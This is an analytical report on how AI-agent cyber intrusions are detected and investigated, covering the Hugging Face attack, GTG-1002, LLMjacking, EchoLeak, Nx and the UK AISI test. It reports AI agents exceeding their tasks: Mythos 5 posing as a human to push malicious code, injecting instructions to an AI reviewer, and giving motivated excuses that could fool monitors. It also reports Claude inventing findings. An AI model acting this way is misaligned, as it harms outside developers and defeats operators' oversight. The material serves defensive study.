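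The agents had already extracted secrets that morning, so even an instant response to the first command would have been too late to protect those secrets. Hugging Face would have had to notice or prevent the file read.

Once the security team was involved, it found and shut down the part of the data service that the agents were abusing, and cut internal network access. With the hosting company's help, it also shut down the outside sandbox that the agents were using. Hugging Face later rebuilt the compromised clusters from scratch and replaced credentials even for clusters that the agents had not reached.

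At Hugging Face, the monitoring system held the evidence but did not notify anyone. OpenAI's failure on 27 June was different, because its staff received an alert, investigated it and let the test continue. A coverage table would list both cases as detected.

### What thousands of failures do for a defender

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters of related actions. The daily totals come from noze.

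| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Building a base outside Hugging Face |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and using stolen credentials |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Exfiltration, attempts to keep access, and cleanup |

On the busiest day, the agents averaged more than five actions a minute. Most actions in the campaign failed. In passages quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company explains that the successful path was hidden among the failed ones, and that defenders had to connect thousands of weak signals while the agents kept trying new routes.

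Failures also create evidence. Suppose 5,000 of the actions touched systems that Hugging Face monitored, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a rule. The company could expect five alerts, and the chance of getting none would be:

0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

So an agent that tries everything will almost certainly trigger at least one alert. But five alerts spread over a weekend are easy to overlook among thousands of others, unless somebody connects them. The number of actions the agent takes also makes the whole attack harder to understand.

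A careful human intruder might avoid these failures, since each one risks discovery. Hatagale argues that checks on individual actions work poorly against an attacker that can fail 17,000 times and keep going. That is true if failing has no consequences for the attacker. A defender can create consequences by suspending an account or isolating a machine after repeated refusals, although a broken program that keeps retrying would sometimes trigger the same response.

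The agents also made mistakes that set them apart from people. Elastic lists several that Hugging Face's responders noticed, such as repeating actions that had already succeeded, following a skilled step with a malformed command, and leaving encryption keys behind. Searches containing the names of security tests hinted at the agents' goal. Elastic recommends using these signs as context for other alerts. That seems right, because a developer's coding agent might do all of these things during normal work.

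Even with the actions grouped, an analyst who spent one minute on each group would need about 105 hours to read them all, because the average group contained only 2.8 actions. Hugging Face used language models to rebuild the sequence, decode the agents' messages and list the stolen credentials. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the days such work would usually take.

Hatagale suggests replaying the recorded attack against a company's detection rules to find the number of the first action that raises an alert. This would be a good use of the recording, but the count would include many actions that Hugging Face could not have detected, however good its rules were. The agents took 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, before they broke in, mostly on other organisations' systems.

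### The logs left in somebody else's sandbox

During the attack, Hugging Face could see a worker opening a file or a stolen credential being used to request a secret. It could not read the agents' reasoning, which was in OpenAI's agent logs.

The agents had used an application on Modal, a cloud service, as their base, and they left logs there. Hugging Face was lucky to retrieve some of these logs while trying to stop the intrusion, and much of what it later learned came from them. The team matched the logs to commands and to work that the agents had submitted to the application, then compared them with its own platform's records.

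This is how Hugging Face's timeline can begin at 02:28 on 9 July, two days before the first secrets left its servers. Its sensors could not have recorded the agents setting up a base on another company's machines. The case fits the prediction that an agent log will help a target only if the attacker leaves a copy behind or a provider shares one.

The recovered logs may even fill gaps in the operator's account. Noze, following Hugging Face's timeline, says the agents were running commands on the Modal application from 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first such command to 08:30. The companies may be counting different events, but a difference of about four and a half hours is a good reason to compare both sets of logs.

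The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs missed most of the stolen secrets. But the agents had also left the key for decoding it in the logs. The team used that key to decode the rest of the traffic and found about four times as many secrets. Otherwise, it might not have known to replace the passwords and keys that the first search missed.

The logs still did not fully reveal the agents' intentions. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face described separating real damage from "decoy activity", which suggests deliberate distraction. The later timeline describes many attempts that failed. A record of the agents' reasoning might have shown whether a particular action was a decoy or a failed attempt, which is often impossible to tell from a list of commands.

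A more careful attacker would have deleted the logs or kept them on its own machines. Hugging Face would then have had to reconstruct the attack from its own records, without the two days of preparation and probably without the key.

### Hosted models refused the forensic work

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack using commercial models over the internet. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code and commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to the later timeline, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

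Forlini describes this as an attempt to fight the attack with Anthropic's models. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face says only that the refusals came when it started to analyse the logs. The refusals clearly hindered the investigation, but there is no good evidence that they delayed the detection of the attack or the decision to cut the agents off.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials and attack data inside the company.

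The attacking agents ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so they faced fewer restrictions than the people investigating them. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider that receives attack code often cannot tell whether the sender is studying an attack or preparing one.

Four days after the disclosure, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) advised security teams to prepare a model they can run themselves. SANS, a security training organisation, also tells defenders to assume they could lose their AI assistance during an incident. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because it hosts them, but the advice is sound. A team that relies on a hosted model should at least test it on old attack records before an emergency.

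### What each company knew, and when

The two companies held different halves of the evidence for a week.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Knew of the intrusion and had cut the agents off | Had not connected its agents with any attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Announced an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing which model was behind it | Had not linked the attack to its own test |
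| 17 July | Heard from OpenAI as a worried customer | Asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Had still heard nothing from OpenAI about its agents | Received an alert and began stopping the test, but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirmed that it had already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Found the credentials among the agents' files and made the connection |

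OpenAI got in touch on 20 July so that Hugging Face could cancel the credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because somebody had used them in the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's package store and the outside storage account where the agents kept files. Any one of these matches would have been a strong lead, much stronger than two incidents happening in the same week.

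Faster sharing after 13 July could not have protected Hugging Face, because the break-in was over, but it might have protected OpenAI. The companies were in contact on 17 July, two days before agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. If they had compared the storage account or the address that day, OpenAI would have had good reason to stop its test before the takeover.

OpenAI wrote as a customer, so Hugging Face had no particular reason to give it evidence from an investigation. Hugging Face may not have found the address in its records by then, and OpenAI did not yet know what its agents had done. The public disclosure contained no addresses or account names that another company could search for. Publishing them might have warned the attacker, but sending them privately to the main AI providers would have carried less risk. Hugging Face already knew that an AI agent was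 responsible, and only a few companies serve the most capable models.

An earlier warning from OpenAI might have helped Hugging Face more. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally made public, and used some of them to create a repository and a relay to other websites. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack, but a report at the time could have prompted Hugging Face to look for other exposed tokens. On 10 July, the agents found 14 working tokens in one public data set on Hugging Face's site and shared them on their message board.

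Hugging Face could have searched its public data sets for such tokens even without warning of an attack. Cancelling them would have removed one easy way to upload a malicious data set, though the agents might have found other tokens or opened an account. Fixing the data service would have blocked this way in, no matter which account the agents used.

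## Attackers who run AI agents from outside

Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it because OpenAI came forward. A spy or criminal who deliberately uses agents to attack won't come forward. The model's provider can still read much of the agent log if the attacker rents the model, but not if the attacker runs an open-weight model (one anybody can download) on private machines.

### GTG-1002, phase by phase

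The attackers in the September 2025 espionage campaign used a rented model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls them GTG-1002 and describes them as a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE more cautiously describes a "likely China nexus".

The attackers built a framework around Claude Code that handed out small technical tasks, kept track of each attack and combined the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and otherwise stepped in mainly to approve exploiting a weakness, using stolen credentials to reach other systems, and taking data out. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

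Anthropic published no records from the targets, so the last column of this table is based on what such steps normally leave behind.

| Phase | What the provider could read in the agent log | What only the target could record |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | The targets' names, and the users' claim to work for security firms | Nothing yet |
| Reconnaissance | The scans and the services they found | Whether a sensor noticed the scans |
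| Finding and using a weakness | The exploit, its test results and a report for human approval | The attacked server's own processes and outgoing connections |
| Stealing credentials and moving on | Certificates from configuration files, and which services accepted which credentials | Every login with those credentials, including any that people made by hand |
| Collecting data | Database contents, a new backdoor account, and Claude's ranking of the data by intelligence value | The total amount of data that left, and any later use of the backdoor |
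| Documentation and handover | Files listing the systems, credentials and methods | What other teams did with the access |

The provider could follow most of the attack, but its log did not always accurately show what had worked. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work. A monitor that trusted the agent's summaries would therefore have counted too many successes. Tool results would be better evidence than the summaries, and the target's login records would be the best evidence of the three.

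MITRE's campaign entry lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, but Anthropic's later study of banned accounts counted 30. Every item in MITRE's list cites Anthropic's report, so the entry doesn't independently confirm that report. Five of the items, such as obtaining tools and writing up results, are preparation or paperwork that can be done without interacting with the target.

The list also has no techniques from the Lateral Movement tactic, even though the entry's introduction mentions lateral movement. The closest item is Valid Accounts, which ATT&CK places under other tactics. A team that tested its coverage against this list alone could skip one of the campaign's main stages.

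### Why the requests looked ordinary

Anthropic says that each task looked legitimate on its own. Security testers routinely scan networks, try passwords and examine databases. The attackers also told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing.

Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that a certain kind of request is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is still only about 3 in 100,000. If ten such requests were independent pieces of evidence, they would multiply the original odds by:

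3^10 ≈ 59,000

The chance would then be about 37%, which is easily enough to justify an investigation.

In practice, the requests are not independent, because an honest tester might well send all ten. Account-level analysis therefore has to look for activity that doesn't fit the user's story, as well as add up how suspicious each request is. GTG-1002's agents worked on several organisations at once, including government agencies in more than one country, and at peak times carried out several operations per second. They also took in far more data than they wrote, which Anthropic treats as evidence that Claude was analysing stolen information.

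A real security firm might have thirty clients and fast tools, but it would be much less likely to have a good reason to rank its clients' private data by intelligence value.

Anthropic banned more than one account in this case, so a provider may also need to connect sessions across accounts, as Brown and colleagues' experimental monitor does.

### How Anthropic found the campaign, and what it published

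Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It does not say whether an automated system or a person noticed first. The company used both automated systems and people to find the 832 accounts in its later study.

The investigation confirmed a handful of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets. In at least one, Claude had already searched a technology company's databases and sorted the results, so Anthropic did not stop the campaign before the damaging stages. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began or whether any target had noticed on its own, so the length of the delay is unknown.

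Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Banning an account stops the agent but doesn't remove a backdoor from the target's systems. The attackers had apparently handed some of their access to other teams, who might not have needed Claude, so only the targets could end those intrusions.

The report can be criticised for giving other potential targets little they could use. It contains no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses, domains or file signatures, that a company could search for in its own logs. Anthropic says it shared information with affected organisations and industry partners, and this may have included such details. But an organisation that Anthropic had not identified as a target had only the report's general description.

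Publishing file signatures might not have helped much, because the attackers relied mainly on open-source tools that honest testers also use. The addresses of the attackers' servers would have been more useful, at least for searching old records. Anthropic's next major report on such attacks did include indicators for several groups.

### Stolen keys and malware that rebuilds itself

That report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic presents itself as having identified the intrusions, but it does not say what first alerted it to the main ones. In two of the clearest cases, the attackers had already stolen data, so Anthropic either detected them late or was slow to stop them.

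GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked and took an estimated 12 to 26 GB of database copies. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model.

The hacktivist's software switched between these keys, so the attack appeared under honest customers' accounts, alongside their normal traffic. This undermines account-level analysis, which works best when each account has one user. A provider could still look for sudden changes in how a key is used, or for similar requests under several keys.

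The key's owner can also help detect misuse. In a different case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks. A customer that checked its usage every day might have noticed much sooner, even without knowing what the criminals were using the key for.

GTG-20006 was a more sophisticated operation. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine, and used Claude in almost every part of the operation. Their agents checked whether security products could detect the attackers' malware. If one could, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until no product detected it.

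Anthropic's agent log could contain that whole cycle. A target would only receive a program that its host sensor didn't recognise. Rules that match known files would be of little use against it, but the attackers' programs stole browser passwords and stopped security updates, and a host sensor could record both actions. The attackers also registered their own devices in victims' cloud accounts, which would appear in a control-plane log.

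The attackers broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that delivered malware. Microsoft published a report on this part of the operation in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Anthropic doesn't say which company detected it first, but Microsoft's report suggests that investigators could find at least this part without the attackers' agent log.

In another case, GTG-10007, Anthropic observed attackers preparing. The attackers, who spoke Chinese, used Claude to look for flaws in a major intrusion detection product and tested what they found in their own lab. The product's customers could not have seen any of this in their records.

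### An intrusion by an unknown model

If the attacker uses no known provider, investigators have to infer from the attacker's actions that an agent was involved. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026 that the cloud security company Sysdig recorded in unusual detail. Sysdig never saw the model, which could have run on the attacker's machine, on somebody else's server or at a commercial provider. The evidence available to the target would look much the same in all three cases.

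| Time (UTC) | What the attacker did | Layer that could record it |
|---|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Opened a terminal on an internet-facing programming server through a known flaw | Host and network |
| 18:24:14 | Began searching files for credentials | Host |
| 19:26:31 | First used a stolen cloud key | Control plane |
| 19:26:52 | Requested a login key from the cloud service's store of secrets | Control plane |
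| 19:30:30 | Used that key to log in to a gateway server | Host and network |
| 19:32:23 | Ran the last command to copy tables from an internal database | Host, and the database's own log |

Sysdig's timeline of the attack covers nearly 69 minutes, although Sysdig describes the attack as taking less than an hour. There was no visible activity from the attacker for most of that time. An alert on the search for credentials would have given defenders about an hour to replace the cloud keys. After the attacker first used the stolen key, defenders had less than six minutes before the last database command. Few security teams could investigate an alert that quickly, so the company would have needed a rule that blocked the key automatically.

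The attacker used a stolen key to send 12 requests for secrets in 22 seconds, through a Cloudflare service that spread them over 11 network addresses. A rule that counted requests by address would have found only one or two from each. The control-plane log recorded the key's use, as the paper analysis had predicted, but the team still had to group the entries by key to find all 12 requests.

### How good the evidence for an agent was

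Clark gives four main reasons for inferring that an agent was choosing the commands as it went along. The other explanations in the table are partly Clark's.

| Sign | Why it suggests an agent | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker copied specific tables from a database that nothing on the gateway server identified | The choice looked like a guess based on similar databases | The attacker had requested a list of tables eight seconds earlier |
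| A comment among the commands meant "See what else we can do" in Chinese | A finished script has no reason to plan its next step | A person may have written or pasted it |
| The commands added separators and limited how much output came back | This helps a model read the results and choose what to do next | A programmer might do the same for an ordinary script |
| Passwords and names from earlier results appeared in later commands | The attacker was adapting to what it found | A person or a well-written script could reuse them |

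The table list weakens the first sign, because the attacker did not need to guess the tables' names if the request worked. It still suggests that the attacker was responding to results during the attack, but a person could have done that too.

The pace of the sessions and the number of addresses don't rule out a human attacker, though Clark argues that a human could not have left the comment while sending commands from six addresses at sub-second speed. The timeline shows eight sessions in 113 seconds, or about one every 14 seconds, and the Cloudflare service would have changed the addresses automatically.

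The signs are much more persuasive together than separately, and an agent is probably the best explanation. The records establish what the attacker did and when, but not which model was involved, who ran it, or whether a person was pasting in commands that an AI assistant had written.

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) also reports that proving AI use in an attack remains difficult. One of its cases was unusual because the attacker had left the framework on a device. Hugging Face was similarly lucky to recover the agents' logs from Modal.

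An agent's commands sometimes include its reasoning. In July 2026, Sysdig described JadePuffer, an operation it assessed to be the first ransomware attack that a language model had run from start to finish. The attacker broke into one server and then moved to another, according to Paganini (2026) in *JADEPUFFER*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* reports that the captured commands included the model's reasons for choosing what to destroy. The attacker holds the agent log, but a host sensor that records whole commands could preserve some of that reasoning for the target.

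The attack encrypted 1,342 configuration items and deleted the originals. The program displayed the encryption key on screen but never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered those items by paying. An agent could have made this mistake, but so could a careless programmer, so it is weak evidence that an agent was involved.

Defenders can respond before they know whether the attacker is a human or an AI agent. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* argues that the same signals catch both, although the speed differs. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) advises defenders to keep working on the fundamentals.

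Knowing that an agent is involved helps the team respond. Agents tend to try another route when one fails, so blocking a single route may achieve little unless the team also replaces the credentials the agent has found. A team that suspects a commercial model can also ask the likely providers to search their logs.

### Decoys for attackers who borrow a model

Some attackers send their requests to a model server that someone has accidentally left open to the internet, which lets them avoid commercial providers without buying their own hardware. This is a form of LLMjacking, the use of stolen or exposed access to a model. The server's owner can record the attacker's instructions.

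*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker whose tool used a model on a server running Ollama, a program for hosting models locally, on 12 June 2026. Because the tool sent its full instructions with each request and Sysdig could observe the server, Sysdig could read every stage of the tool's logic, from identifying software to extracting passwords and gaining higher privileges.

All the targets in the captured instructions were private practice systems, so the instructions did not show an attack on a real organisation. Clark says the tool's purpose is still unclear. The model names in the requests were also poor evidence of what was running, because the tool requested at least seven models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that an Ollama server doesn't offer.

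Researchers have counted about 175,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet. Most of their owners probably wouldn't notice an attacker, because a company that doesn't know its server is exposed is unlikely to read the server's logs. It might only notice a heavier load than usual.

Defenders can deliberately set up such a server as a decoy. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Symantec's decoy AI service received more than 127,000 requests from outside. In summer 2026, the decoy captured the instructions for an agent with about 74 tools, designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The decoy did not run the tools, so Symantec could not tell whether the agent could do what it was designed to do.

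This gives defenders something close to an agent log without help from the attacker or a commercial provider. It could also give early warning of new methods. But defenders can't use it to detect an attacker whose model runs entirely on private hardware, or to learn that a particular company is under attack.

For that, a company needs decoys inside its own network. *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab* (Schoenhentz, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent attacked a deliberately weak Windows network. The agent's first scan reached a decoy machine, and a firewall then automatically blocked the agent's address. The decoy's maker ran the test, and it did not cover an attacker who used many addresses, as the one in May did. If the scan comes from a compromised machine inside the company, isolating that machine would be more effective than blocking an outside address.

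### Watching the attacker's control panel

Investigators have also found agents through attackers' mistakes. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered about two dozen exposed installations of Cairn, an open-source system for coordinating AI agents, that people were using for malicious activity. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) carries a Reuters account of what he saw.

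One Chinese-speaking attacker had used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites since 25 September and had broken into sites belonging to over 100 companies. The attacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Fagerland estimated that the AI use cost $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in.

The evidence that agents did the work is stronger here than in the May intrusion, because Fagerland could watch them through the exposed system. It is less certain which models they used, but the campaign appeared to use both DeepSeek, a Chinese model family, and Anthropic's Claude Code. If so, each provider may have received only part of the agent log, which would make the whole attack harder to recognise. An attacker could also run the most revealing tasks on a private model and send only harmless-looking tasks to a commercial one.

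Reuters could not determine how much data the attacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The engine maker Cummins said it was investigating a report about a site that an outside supplier ran for it. Neither statement shows whether the company's own monitors had detected the intrusion.

Defenders may have had plenty of time to detect the probing. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours of it, whereas in the May attack, less than six minutes passed between the first use of the stolen cloud key and the last database command. During those hours of probing, the attacked website could record repeated failed requests, and its host sensors might record unusual errors. But public websites receive automated probes all the time, so a monitor would have to link the agent's attempts to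 one another to tell them apart from the rest. If the agent kept changing addresses, grouping requests by the part of the site they tested might work better than grouping them by sender.

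## Incidents that ran through mail, code repositories and web services

Some attacks cause almost none of the failed requests that hours of probing a website would, because each step uses a channel the company keeps open on purpose, such as incoming mail, a public code repository or a cloud service its staff use all day. Host and network sensors can record these steps, but little about them would trigger an alert.

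### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, a model follows an outsider's text as an instruction. This works because the model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has fetched as one sequence of text. The software can label the parts, and developers train models to follow instructions according to those labels, but a model may still follow an instruction from the wrong part.

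In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the agent. Hijackings usually involve indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves the instructions where an agent will fetch them, such as in an email or a comment on a software project. This requires no malware and no account at the target. The hijacked agent then acts with whatever permissions its user has given it.

A monitor can recognise an indirect injection much more easily if the agent log marks where each piece of text came from. If the software pastes an email into the prompt without a label, someone reading the log may not be able to tell the outsider's sentences from the employee's.

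### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot disclose that material by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

The email could sit unopened until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot would then retrieve it along with internal documents, follow its instructions and put confidential details into a web address in its reply. When the employee's browser displayed the reply, it would contact that address without the employee clicking anything, sending the details out.

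Microsoft already had defences against this, including a filter for injected instructions and a list of addresses that the page could contact. The email got past the filter because it read like a message to a human colleague, and the data left through one of Microsoft's own services, which the list allowed.

EchoLeak was a research finding, and no one is known to have exploited it. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published the details in June. Microsoft reported no evidence that the flaw had affected any customer. However, customers might not have noticed a successful attack, because it would have looked to them like an employee asking Copilot a question.

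The most reliable control would have been to keep mail from outside senders out of any answer that also draws on internal documents. Many companies would dislike this because employees often need help with both together, such as checking a customer's complaint against the contract. A less disruptive rule would stop replies from loading anything from the web unless the user clicks. This would remove the automatic leak, but an employee could still click on a bad link.

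### The Nx compromise

Nx is a tool for building and testing large software projects. In August 2025, an attacker exploited an ordinary software flaw in the project's automatic checks on proposed code changes and stole the credential used to publish new versions. The flaw did not involve an AI agent.

The attacker published the first malicious version at 22:32 UTC on 26 August. When a developer's machine installed it, a script ran automatically and searched for passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for AI command-line tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If the script found one, it started the tool with permission requests turned off and asked for help finding valuable files, but some of the tools refused. The script then uploaded what it had collected to a new public repository in the developer's own account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and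 share code. It also changed a settings file so that opening a new terminal would shut down the machine.

A user's public report alerted the Nx team about two hours after the first malicious version appeared. The package registry removed the malicious versions at 02:44, a little over four hours after the first appeared, and GitHub took down the repositories later that morning. By then anyone could have copied the stolen credentials. In the following days, attackers used some of those credentials to make companies' private repositories public.

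The Nx team could have prevented the release by publishing only through its build system with short-lived credentials, as it does now. Developers could have stopped the theft by not letting installation scripts run automatically, and most companies could have stopped it by waiting a day before installing new versions. A rule against starting AI tools with permission requests turned off would have made only a modest difference, because it would have blocked just the AI part of the attack and the script could search for files without AI.

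### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on two cyber ranges, in 122 runs total. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters for dangerous hacking requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The agents did not need to escape their sandboxes because they could do all of this over the connection AISI had provided.

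In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of what followed. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and concluded that the machine would download software from a particular project there. The project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

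Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account, proposed a malicious change to an open-source project and emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user. After a maintainer rejected the change, the model tried a rewritten version and used a second account to argue for it, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*. An outside developer used an isolated environment to run other code that the model had uploaded, and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The maintainers never accepted the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

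The mistaken instructions do not fully explain the behaviour. AISI says agents acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

### How AISI noticed

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the proposed code change. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

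The alert owed a lot to luck. Mythos 5 used Tor, which AISI was more likely to notice, because GitHub's restrictions got in its way. If GitHub had let it sign up over a normal connection, AISI's network sensors would have recorded only encrypted traffic to a site that programmers visit constantly.

The agent log contained the evidence earlier, as the paper analysis predicted for an operator's own agent, but AISI had no monitor reading the logs while the tests ran. The quick response also may not have ended the worst run. Anthropic says this run ended when the model used up its token budget, the total amount of text it was allowed to process, while still pressing the maintainers. The people who examined the code protected the project.

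XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5 had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of eight other runs. A host sensor should have been able to record the failed logins. According to AISI's August report, no agent attacked AISI's systems, so Anthropic and AISI may be classifying that computer differently.

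In five of the eight runs, Mythos 5, the agent under test, expected an AI to review its code and tried to include instructions for that reviewer, a form of prompt injection. AISI's agent log would show Mythos 5 writing the instructions, but only the target's agent log could show another agent reading them.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. OpenAI's agents did much the same on their message board. OpenAI owned the board's server and could have counted the entries, but AISI would have had to find the link between the agents in its own agent logs or get help from GitHub.

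AISI could have prevented the attack on the project by letting agents download from GitHub but not create accounts or post. A list of permitted sites can't enforce this, because agents can download and post on the same site. The operator needs either a gateway that inspects requests or its own copy of the software that agents are likely to need. A copy is safer as long as nobody can use it to reach the internet. OpenAI's package store failed because it allowed this.

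AISI now requires a justification for internet access in each test and is building monitors that can block actions during a run. According to Bot Mutiny, it has also committed to keeping such tests offline until it has stronger controls. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*), and the three-day gap supports his view.

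### Would a monitor have believed the agent?

An AI monitor reading the log during the worst run would have seen the agent describe its targets as simulated "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how firmly the model held to this description. They resumed the task from just before the malicious submission, with a simulator answering the agent's commands so that nothing reached the internet. They also edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, inserting as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

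Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers asked it about the situation separately, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning", but say their evidence about its cause is indirect because they lack information about the model's training.

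Such excuses could also mislead a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's offline monitor, which checks transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed a separate incident involving Mythos 5 for this reason. An agent may also attack without mentioning harm in its reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the transcripts with attacks contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

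Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test immediately. This is consistent with the finding about the offline monitor, since a filter that looks for hacking can flag it however the agent justifies it. But like OpenAI's customer safeguards, Anthropic's would probably have flagged the assigned hacking as well. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that invited customers get Mythos 5 without those safeguards, so they would need some other monitor.

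A more promising check is whether the task names the project, person or address as a target, regardless of the agent's explanation. From the start of the GitHub run, the agent was acting on something the task had not named as a target. The monitor would have to get the list of targets from the operator, because the agent had convinced itself that the list was longer.

An operator could also pause the agent and question a copy of it. In the replays, the copy's answers were often more accurate than the agent's behaviour. However, this worked reliably only after the researchers added evidence. Without it, Mythos 5 often said that the maintainer was simulated. I would not use such answers as the only check.

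A monitor's warning might help while an agent is still planning an attack, but after the attack starts, the monitor would need to block the action. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% when Anthropic edited the transcript to show that the developers were real. Even at the planning stage, a warning may reduce attacks by less than the edit did, because the edit changed what the model itself appeared to have thought.

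Other models also behave this way. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its output usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of samples or fewer, but they also more often identified the scenarios as alignment tests, so the improvement is not a good reason for an operator to relax its monitoring.

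### The first trace in each record

The table compares the three cases, with mail service and GitHub logs classed as control-plane logs. The EchoLeak column describes the traces an attack would have left, and several other entries are inferences from what each kind of record normally contains.

| | EchoLeak | Nx, on a developer's machine | AISI's GitHub run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics reached | Initial Access, Collection, Exfiltration | Initial Access, Execution, Credential Access, Collection, Exfiltration, Impact | Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Stealth; Initial Access attempted |
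| Agent log | The outsider's email among the retrieved sources | A request to search for valuable files | The plan to go through a GitHub project |
| Host sensor | A browser displaying a normal page | An installer starting a script, which starts an AI tool | Commands on a machine set up for hacking |
| Network sensor | An encrypted connection to a Microsoft service | A package download, then uploads to GitHub | Connections to GitHub, then Tor traffic |
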